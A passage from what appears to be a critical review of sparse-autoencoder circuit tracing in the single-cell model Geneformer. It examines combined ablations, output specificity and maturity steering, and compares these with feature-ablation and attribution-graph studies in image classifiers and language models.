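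The second is biological coherence, which a researcher could calculate for annotated sources at every level of the annotation score, both for edges and for pairs with no edge. This would show how much of the 52.9% depends on choosing sources with many terms.

These comparisons should not need another run of the model, because they require only each source's labels, activation frequency and list of edges, and Kendiukhov has released the code, feature catalogues and circuit graphs. The first thing to check is whether the saved graph contains all 1,393,850 edges. If it keeps only the 50 strongest edges from each source to each target layer, as the selective study's graph appears to, no source could have more than 150 edges, and most of the differences in connectivity would be lost. Each source's uncapped edge count would then have to come from the program's other outputs or from repeating the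 17.7-hour experiment.

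## Steering and combined ablation: which features were tested

Edge counts measure how many later features respond to an ablation, but not how features combine or affect the model's output. Kendiukhov studied both in three smaller Geneformer experiments. One used features from matching pathways and another used richly annotated features, so neither tested unannotated features. In the third, Kendiukhov chose features that track how mature a cell is, and half of them have no annotation.

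### Ablating two or three features together

In the layer-5 study, Kendiukhov assembled eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. The features in a triplet had the same or related pathway annotations. Three triplets represented vesicle transport, two mitosis and two metabolism, and one combined DNA damage response with mitosis. Kendiukhov ablated each feature alone, each pair, and all three together, using 200 cells per condition, and compared the effects with a redundancy ratio:

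R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

Here d_A is the effect on a target when only feature A is ablated, and d_ABC is the effect when A, B and C are all ablated. The ratio for pairs has two terms in the denominator instead of three. If ablating each feature alone gives a d of −1 and ablating all three gives −1.8, then R is 1.8/3 = 0.6. Kendiukhov interprets a ratio below 1 as redundancy and a ratio above 1 as synergy.

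The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets, with no synergy. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. The layer-5 study attributes the pair result to the earlier tracing study, but in the March version of that study Kendiukhov lists ablating two features at once as unexplored, so it is unclear how Kendiukhov chose the pairs.

The triplets contain no unannotated features, so they provide little evidence about them. Going by the atlas's annotation rates, 83% of possible triplets with one live feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11 include at least one unannotated feature.

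Features from the same pathway are also especially likely to overlap, because they respond to many of the same genes and the earlier one often drives the later one. With the multi-tissue SAEs, for example, Kendiukhov found that ablating a DNA damage feature in layer 0 lowers a DNA damage feature in layer 5 (d = −3.84), and that ablating either one lowers a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.30 and −2.66). The layer-0 feature probably affects layer 17 partly through the layer-5 feature. Adding the two effects counts this route twice, but ablating both features removes it only once, so the joint effect should be smaller than the sum. Features from unrelated pathways might overlap much less. The one mixed triplet is a weak test of this, since DNA damage response and mitosis are closely linked.

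However, features with a shared meaning don't always have overlapping effects. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in some layers, jointly ablating the top two features that respond to French text harmed the model's predictions on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

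### What the ratio would be without redundancy

A ratio below 1 may not indicate overlap, because d is a mean divided by a standard deviation, and standard deviations don't add the way means do.

Suppose each of three ablations lowers a target by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across cells, so each d is −1. Suppose also that the effects add and vary independently from cell to cell. Ablating all three then lowers the target by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 + 4) = 3.46. So d is −1.73 and R is 0.58, even though the features don't overlap.

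In general, n independent effects with equal standard deviations give a ratio of 1/√n if they add:

| Features ablated | Reported ratio | Ratio if the effects simply add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The reported ratios almost exactly match this calculation's predictions, so the formula alone could explain why redundancy appears to increase from pairs to triplets.

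The absence of synergy is equally hard to interpret, because requiring R to exceed 1 would miss moderate synergy. The additive ratio is 0.58, so the joint effect of a triplet would have to exceed the sum of the separate effects by about 73% before R passed 1.

This argument assumes that Kendiukhov calculated d as in the tracing study, by dividing by the standard deviation of the changes. If the divisor was the standard deviation of the target's activity, which would be similar in every condition, additive effects in the same direction would give a ratio near 1, and 0.59 would be evidence of overlap. The close match in the table makes the first calculation more likely, but only checking the code could confirm it. The effects may also not be independent, since a cell with many active cell-division genes might respond strongly to all three ablations. In that case, additive effects would give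 ratios lower than 0.71 and 0.58. Recalculating R from the mean changes, without dividing by any standard deviation, would avoid the problem.

"Redundancy" can also mean that one component takes over when another fails, which should raise the ratio. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in GPT-2, where three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) help the model complete a sentence with the correct name. Ablating those three reduces the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A ratio below 1 in Geneformer is therefore not evidence that features back each other up.

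Researchers can study combinations of features without using labels. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt in three language models. They removed random subsets of these features and measured the effect on the model's output directly, so their results don't depend on a ratio of d values. Individual effects often explained most of the variation, including about 98% on a typical prompt for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Adding terms for pairs of features still improved the predicted ranking of new subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The same design in Geneformer would include unannotated features whenever they were among the most active, and would show whether they interact differently from annotated ones.

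### Effects on the model's output

For the atlas, Kendiukhov tested whether ablating a feature changes Geneformer's predictions mainly for the genes in its annotation. The experiment covered 50 richly annotated features in layer 11, out of 2,583 annotated features in that layer, with 200 cells for each. The measure compares changes in the logits, the scores from which the model makes its predictions:

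specificity = |mean change at target genes| / |mean change at other genes|

Specificity is the mean change at target genes, which are those that match the feature's annotation, divided by the mean change at other genes. The median specificity was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six above 10.

An unannotated feature has no target genes, so it has no specificity score. As with biological coherence, tracing more features can't provide one. The experiment shows that some richly annotated features have focused effects on the output, but it doesn't show whether these effects are more focused than the effects of other features.

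A score above 1 is also somewhat expected, even if later layers don't use the pathway as a whole. Ablating a feature directly changes the stream at the genes where the feature is active, which include the top genes behind its annotation, so the predictions for those genes should tend to change more than those for other genes.

The highest specificity scores depend heavily on the denominator, which is the absolute value of the mean change at non-target genes. A cell differentiation feature ranks first, at 114.5, because its mean change was only 0.002 at other genes, compared with −0.208 at its target genes. One mitotic spindle feature changed its target genes more than 13 times as much (−2.799) but scored only 7.6 because it also affected other genes. The denominator can be small even when a feature has large effects on other genes, because the formula averages the changes before taking the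 absolute value, so increases and decreases can cancel.

A version of the test that doesn't need annotations would use the 20 genes that activate each feature most strongly as that feature's targets. Every live feature has such a list, so a researcher could compare annotated and unannotated features. Averaging the absolute changes at individual genes would also prevent increases and decreases from cancelling out.

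In scGPT, the same experiment on 50 features in layer 7 gave a median of 0.98, and no feature scored above 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the experiment giving every gene an expression value of 1.0, because the original values had not been saved. This is plausible, since identical values remove much of what distinguishes one cell from another. The tracing study used real expression values and found strong effects between scGPT features, but it didn't measure specificity in the output. Repeating the output experiment with real values would test this explanation.

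### Steering cells toward maturity

The steering experiment is more useful for the question of selection because it includes both annotated and unannotated features. Kendiukhov took 14 "switch features", whose activity changes as cells mature, and tested whether amplifying them made Geneformer's output more like a mature cell's. Seven of the 14 are unannotated. At the atlas's annotation rates, 14 random features from the same layers would include about six unannotated ones, so choosing switch features doesn't appear to favour either group much.

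The cells came from a set of 481 immune cells that Kendiukhov had ordered by pseudotime, an estimate of how far each cell has progressed in its development. Kendiukhov steered cells from the earliest 30% in which the feature was active. Steering adds extra copies of the feature's contribution to the stream:

h′ = h + (α − 1) × a × d

Here h is the original stream, a is the feature's activity, and d is its direction (not Cohen's d). Kendiukhov used α = 2 and α = 5, which multiply the feature's contribution by two and by five.

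Kendiukhov scored each output by its similarity to the gene expression of the most mature 10% of cells, minus its similarity to that of the least mature 10%. A cell counted as moving toward maturity if steering raised this score.

| Source layers | Features | Annotated | Unannotated | Share of cells moved toward maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 11 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0% to 58% in layers 0 and 11 |
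| 17 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

All three layer-17 features moved every tested cell toward maturity, and two of them are unannotated, so an unannotated feature can have a consistent effect in a direction that makes biological sense. A researcher who steered only annotated features would have found only one of the three.

The result can't show how common such features are, because only two unannotated features were tested. Even if they were a random sample of all the unannotated layer-17 features that track maturation, a 95% confidence interval for the share that push cells toward maturity would run from 16% to 100%. Testing each feature in many cells doesn't narrow this range. The experiment also has no comparison group of features that don't track maturation, so it provides little evidence about unannotated features in general, including the hubs in layer 5.

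The agreement between cells is also easier to get in layer 17 than in earlier layers, because only the output stage follows it. The intervention adds the same direction in every cell, and no later layer can change its effect according to the rest of the cell's contents. A feature that is more active in mature cells may also point toward the genes those cells express, in which case amplifying it would almost automatically raise the score.

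Finally, steering changed the score by only about 0.001 to 0.003, while each of the two similarities used in the score can range from −1 to 1. Kendiukhov acknowledges that changes this small may not matter biologically. Dividing them by the normal difference in score between early and mature cells would show how far steering moves a cell. Without that comparison, the experiment supports a claim about the direction of the effect, but not that any of these features, annotated or not, controls the model's representation of a cell's maturity.

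## Experiments in other networks: do clear labels predict causal effect?

Kendiukhov's output and steering experiments covered only a handful of unannotated features. Researchers have ablated many more features in image classifiers and language models, and some compared the effects with how clear each feature's meaning was. In these experiments, a clear label often predicts which outputs an ablation will change, but is a poor predictor of how much they will change.

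### Class-selective units in image classifiers

The question is older than sparse autoencoders. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond mainly to one class of image matter most to a classifier. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a feature map, which applies one pattern detector across the whole image. They scored each unit by

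selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activity for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection, highly selective units mattered no more than the rest.

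Depth may explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers, so pooling the layers would make selective units look less important even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analyzed each layer separately, they found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. A comparison of annotated and unannotated features in Geneformer would also need to treat each layer separately, because annotation rates and edge counts both vary between layers.

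Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy class by class. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, large losses in a few of them have little effect on the average.

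Removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class but less damage overall. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well each unit's active area overlapped with regions that people had labelled with one of 1,198 visual concepts. This overlap is the closest counterpart to Kendiukhov's annotation quality score. It also predicted damage to the worst-affected class, though less strongly than selectivity did. The total size of a unit's weights, which doesn't depend on labels, predicted both kinds of damage.

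Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't show whether a network needs selective units. Ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to use it, and if several units carry the same information, removing one may change little. So they trained networks from scratch with an added loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity 2.5-fold didn't change accuracy, and reducing it about 20-fold lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In another network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

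Networks can therefore do well with few selective units. But this doesn't settle the question for circuit tracing, which is whether the selective units in an ordinary network have larger effects than the others. The ablation evidence on that is mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the weak result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many units together. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a language experiment in which ablating units selective for linguistic properties did more harm than ablating less selective ones.

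Morcos and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to directions that represent something narrower than a whole class. SAE features often do, so experiments on them are a closer comparison for Geneformer.

### Activity scores and attribution

Guo and colleagues followed their proof about observational evidence with experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task.

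For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical importance score called FDFI ranks one feature first among 39 candidates, but ablating that feature raises the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises the probability to 0.403, even though it alters the model's activity only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example using a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

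They then tried to predict the direction of a single ablation's effect. Among ablations that had any effect, a gradient calculated for each prompt gave the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, here a regression of the answer's log-probability on the feature's activity, was right in only 17% to 35%.

The probe's score needs explaining, because guessing would be right half the time. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, and many features are active only at earlier tokens. For those it predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss. Without these cases, their tables leave 331 feature–task pairs for which the probe and attribution both predict a non-negligible change, and the two agree on its direction in 217 (66%). Activity therefore carries some information about the direction, but much less than the gradient does. Probes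 that averaged over all the tokens rarely predicted no change, yet they still disagreed with attribution about the direction in 16% to 54% of cases.

In the last experiment, Guo and colleagues used each of six rules to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated each set as a group on held-out prompts. The table gives the mean size of the effect in standard deviations. For four of the rules, the figures come from subtracting the differences they report.

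| Rule for choosing features | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference in group means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Below 0.01 |

Attribution beat correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. Its advantage over FDFI was uncertain, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 1.44. The design also favours attribution, because attribution selects features whose effects add up in one direction. The other rules may choose strong features whose effects cancel, so the table probably understates their individual effects.

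These experiments show that a feature can have a strong statistical link to a behaviour and almost no effect on it. They don't show whether labelled Geneformer features have larger or smaller effects than the rest, because the scores aren't labels and Guo and colleagues didn't compare labelled features with unlabelled ones.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, in steering experiments, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions were close to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, perhaps because an SAE can split one concept among several features. An unannotated Geneformer feature close to an annotated one might also have a similar effect.

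In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that the feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered Gemma 2 models much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the target concept.

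It is not surprising that the output score succeeds, since it already includes a measured effect. The input score's failure matters more for Geneformer, because Kendiukhov's atlas also labels features using input-side evidence, namely the genes that activate them.

### Single-token features

Some language-model features respond to just one word and its variants. Their labels are about as clear as labels can be, and they imply a definite causal effect. For example, ablating the feature for "chair" should lower the model's score for "chair".

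Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this at 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. They compared each single-token feature with a random feature from the same SAE that was similarly active. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating the single-token features lowered the predicted word's score significantly more than ablating the random features did.

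Part of this result could come from how Cho and colleagues chose features for the ablations, since they picked ones whose directions were close to the vector for one word. Gemma uses the same word vectors at its input and output, so subtracting such a direction tends to lower that word's score whatever the layers in between do. They checked this with controls that were equally well aligned with word vectors, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

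The labels predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size. Features for numbers lowered the word's score by 0.52 on average, while features for ordinary nouns lowered it by only 0.06. Only 13% of the noun features changed the score by more than 0.1. All these features have clear labels, so clarity can't explain the difference between the two groups.

The effect also depended on the SAE and the model:

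| Model | SAE family | Layers with the predicted damage | Layers that affect a later layer | Features whose word keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
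| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

The last column gives the share of features for which the word's rank in that layer's readout is at most twice its original value after the ablation. A high share suggests that other features carry the same information.

LlamaScope stands out, but Cho and colleagues applied it only to Llama-based models, so the cause could be the model rather than the SAE. The two Gemma models give cleaner evidence because each was tested with two SAE families. For 627 pairs of features that represent the same word in the same model, ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than ablating its GemmaScope counterpart did. A smaller experiment that changed only the SAE's activation function found the opposite difference, so other parts of the training procedure are the likely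 cause. Kendiukhov trained two sets of SAEs for Geneformer, and any difference between annotated and unannotated features could vary between them too.

Which effect was larger depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, ablating features in the last quarter of layers lowered the word's score about 13 times as much as ablating features in the first quarter, but the early ablations disturbed later layers about seven times as much as the late ones did. Ranking Geneformer features by edge count could therefore give a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the output.

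Results from one network may also not carry over directly to another. In GPT-2, single-token features persist across layers more strongly than features with mixed meanings, while in Geneformer, the features that persist across layers almost never have an annotation.

### Very clear features with weak effects

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears once. Munigety trained an SAE on one layer's activations at the last token and found features that are much more active when a particular name is the answer than when it is the repeated name. A feature's selectivity is the ratio of these two activities.

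Ablating one such feature typically reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7 when that name was the answer, and barely changed it on other prompts. So the labels correctly predicted where the effects would appear. But across the ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). The features for "Sid" and "Eve", with ratios of 321 and 165, had the two smallest effects.

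The experiment is better evidence against a strong positive relationship than for a negative one, which ten features are too few to establish. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, and the correlation between ranks is weaker, at −0.41. Munigety writes that the three most selective features have the three smallest effects, but in the table of results, the least selective of the ten, for "Dan", has the third smallest. The highest ratios may also be uninformative about the features, since a ratio becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero.

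Munigety's results for reworded prompts may be more important. The same features stayed active when the sentence was reworded, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect can therefore halve while the evidence behind a label stays the same. In Kendiukhov's multi-tissue experiment, the same features, with the same labels, similarly had far fewer edges in tissue cells.

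In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy network where every feature's correct label was known. The network compressed 32 known features into eight numbers and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activity, matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and ablated the match. Ablation specificity is the drop in the intended output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

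Better matches tended to have more specific effects. The correlation between match quality and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657 when results from a good SAE and a deliberately poor one were pooled. In a later run that separated the two SAEs and left out inactive matches, the correlation was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one.

Some nearly perfect matches had no effect. In the good SAE, two of the 22 matched features had a similarity above 0.999 but were never active when the known feature was present. The network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions. Bal's similarity score ignores sign, so both members of a pair matched the same SAE feature, which could be active for only one of them. A signed score would have shown that these matches were false.

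Bal's abstract also gives a much higher figure of up to 77% inert features in the poor SAE. The abstract describes this as a share of the features that passed the matching threshold, but it is 17 of all 22 matches, and only one of those 17 had passed.

The labels in Kendiukhov's layer-5 study could have the same problem, because they come from comparing a feature's direction with gene embeddings. A feature could point towards a group of genes without being active for them. The atlas avoids this by basing its labels on activity. Checking whether the listed genes activate the feature would catch such errors in the layer-5 labels.

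### Effects that change with the context

A feature can also have a clear function without having the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated each of several thousand features in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's logits.

They expected features tied to facts to be the most consistent, and selected them using a task about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such features with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in a single consistent direction. Another 239 features supported operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only three of them had a consistent direction. This makes sense because a copying feature should raise the logit of a different word each time.

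This could affect edge counts in Geneformer. An edge requires a consistent response, so a feature whose effects vary between cells could matter a great deal and still have few edges. If annotated features mostly represent fixed content and unannotated ones more often support operations, counting edges would understate the importance of the unannotated group. However, the problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a consistent direction across the whole vocabulary is a much stricter standard than a consistent response in one target feature.

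Hoang and colleagues found the second group without using labels, by keeping features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and across most versions of its prompt. In one task, the model had to find a clue among distracting words and give the matching answer. Ablating nine of the chosen features together lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the chosen features reduced performance more than ablating matched controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, so consistent activity across a task can identify influential features even if nobody has described them.

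### Dense features

The most frequently active features can be especially hard to label. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined such dense features in GPT-2. The two most active ones tracked position in the text and were each active on more than a third of tokens. Other dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the less active member of each pair seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were failures of sparse autoencoder training.

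Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found evidence that dense features are more than a side effect of training. They removed the directions that dense features occupy from the model's activity and trained new SAEs on what remained. This suppressed new dense features, which should have come back if training alone produced them. Sun and colleagues conclude that dense features serve structural functions in early layers, semantic ones in middle layers and output-related ones in the final layers.

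Geneformer could well have similar features. Its input is a ranked list, so a feature that tracks position would represent a gene's relative activity. The feature's top genes could come from many unrelated pathways, in which case the enrichment test would give it no annotation. It would also be active at many genes per cell, which could give it many edges. Some of the eight unannotated features among the 20 most connected in layer 5 may be like this. Their activation frequencies and a plot of their activity against gene rank would be enough to check this.

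### What the designs can show about Geneformer

The effect to expect from annotated features depends on how it is measured. Zhou, Cho and Munigety all found that features with clear meanings affect the outputs their labels suggest. By analogy, annotated Geneformer features should affect the genes in their annotations more than other genes, as most of the 50 in Kendiukhov's output experiment did. Selecting features by annotation could therefore make the model's circuits look more neatly divided by biological process than they are.

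There is much less reason to expect annotated features to have more edges. An edge count measures how widely an effect spreads. The nearest equivalent in the image classifiers is damage to overall accuracy, which clear labels did not predict well. This fits the layer-5 data, where the best-annotated features had about as many edges as the average feature. But accuracy and edge counts are different quantities, and none of the language-model studies counted how many later features respond to each ablation.

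The choice of features also limits most of these studies. Munigety ablated only the most selective features, and Guo and colleagues ablated only those selected by one of their rules. Both studies can compare features within the chosen group, but they can't estimate how that group differs from the rest of the dictionary. Cho and colleagues came closer to doing so because they drew controls from the remaining features. However, they matched the controls to the chosen features on strength of activity, which removes one of the differences that selection might create.

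Zhou and colleagues' design fits the problem best. They ablated every unit in a layer, scored how well each one matched a human concept, and related that score to both broad and specific damage. In Geneformer, plotting layer-5 edge counts against annotation scores would show only how broad each feature's effects are. Assessing specific effects would require measuring how narrowly each feature's edges concentrate on related targets, which would be possible only for targets with annotations.

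## Tracing methods that choose features by effect and label them afterwards

Researchers who trace circuits in language models usually start with an output, find the features that affect it, and only then work out what those features represent. Kendiukhov's selective study reverses this order. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that follows the usual order. The software calculates how features affect each other and the output, removes the weak contributors, and displays the rest for a user to name and group.

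When features are chosen by their effect, an unannotated feature can enter the circuit as easily as an annotated one. But researchers still choose which outputs to explain, which features to name and which graphs to publish. Estimates of a feature's effect also have biases.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m that measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads the first input but the feature takes the value it has on the second:

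IE = m(first input, with the feature at its second value) − m(first input)

For example, a feature might have an activity of 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". If setting the activity to 4 while the model processes "The teacher" raises m from −3 to −1, the feature's indirect effect is 2.

Marks and colleagues estimated this by attribution, multiplying the gradient of m by the change in activity. With a gradient of 0.4 at the starting value, the estimate in the example would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A single gradient underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two values. They then averaged each feature's estimates over many input pairs and kept the features whose average exceeded a threshold. They selected the edges with a similar calculation. None of these steps uses a label. Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that gradients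 are better than correlations for finding influential features.

The circuits also include error nodes, which carry the part of the model's activity that the SAEs miss. Marks and colleagues scored these nodes the same way as features, although nobody can interpret them. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the SAEs had missed activity that mattered for the task. Geneformer's SAEs also miss part of the residual stream. Kendiukhov never tested that part as a source, so even exhaustive tracing can't find edges that start there.

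To check how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the metric with all nodes at their averages and m_full is the metric for the intact model. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance. Circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

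The effort of labelling still limited what they described. For their detailed case study, they raised the threshold until the circuits were small enough to annotate by hand, which left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. This kept the highest-ranked features, whether or not anyone could label them, but each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour went unexplained.

Crowdworkers rated the features in the Pythia circuits as more interpretable than random features from the same SAEs. On these tasks, features with large effects also tended to be easier to understand, so selecting features by interpretability would probably have overstated the average feature's effect. This may not hold for other behaviours, because people already understand subject–verb agreement well and should find its features easy to recognise.

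Labels were also useful after the features had been selected. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They traced a circuit of 67 Pythia features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on its worst group from 24.4% to 76.0%, while ablating the same number of random features made no difference.

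### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a different kind of feature. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers trained a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can replace the MLPs. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

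The replacement is imperfect. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The output then matches exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

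edge weight = activity of the source × a fixed weight for that prompt

This gives the edges without ablating anything, but even a short prompt can produce millions of them. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of nodes on each other along paths of any length is

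B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to 80% of the total influence. On one prompt about an acronym, this leaves 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a 95% threshold.

The researchers label features only after pruning, mainly by reading text that activates them. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered in the acronym task, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode.

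Influence predicts the effects of real ablations reasonably well. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and the measured effect on later features averaged 0.72.

### An unlabelled feature in a small graph

In an invented example, a model gives "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Three of its features have the labels "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and a fourth, U, has none. After rescaling, the answer receives 0.5 of its input from "Texas", 0.3 from U and 0.2 from "capital". The "Texas" feature receives 0.6 from U, 0.3 from "Dallas" and 0.1 from an error node. The other three features receive all their input from the words of the prompt, which the ranking leaves out for simplicity.

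| Node | Paths to the answer | Influence | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| "capital" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 13% |
| "Dallas" | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Error node | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 | 3% |

Pruning at 80% keeps U and "Texas", which together have 73% of the influence. It removes "capital", because adding it would take the total to 87%. A researcher would then look at what activates U, and might or might not be able to name it.

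An annotation filter would instead keep the three labelled features and drop U. The graph would show "Dallas" as the only feature behind "Texas", although "Dallas" supplies just 30% of the input to "Texas". In Kendiukhov's selective study, U could appear as a target but never as a source, so the edge from U to "Texas" would be missing.

### Prompts, groups and published graphs

Interpretability also affects the results when researchers choose which cases to show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their case studies from these successes and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample".

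The bias formula for traced and untraced features also applies to prompts. If tracing succeeds more often on prompts whose features are easy to name, the published circuits will look tidier than the model's circuits usually are. However, Lindsey and colleagues present the cases only as proof that certain mechanisms exist.

These tracing methods keep some of what researchers can't fully interpret. Error nodes stay in the graphs and indicate how incomplete the explanation is. Researchers can also include a feature with mixed meanings in a supernode if part of its meaning fits the prompt. For example, one member of a "Michael Jordan" supernode in Ameisen and colleagues' work responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

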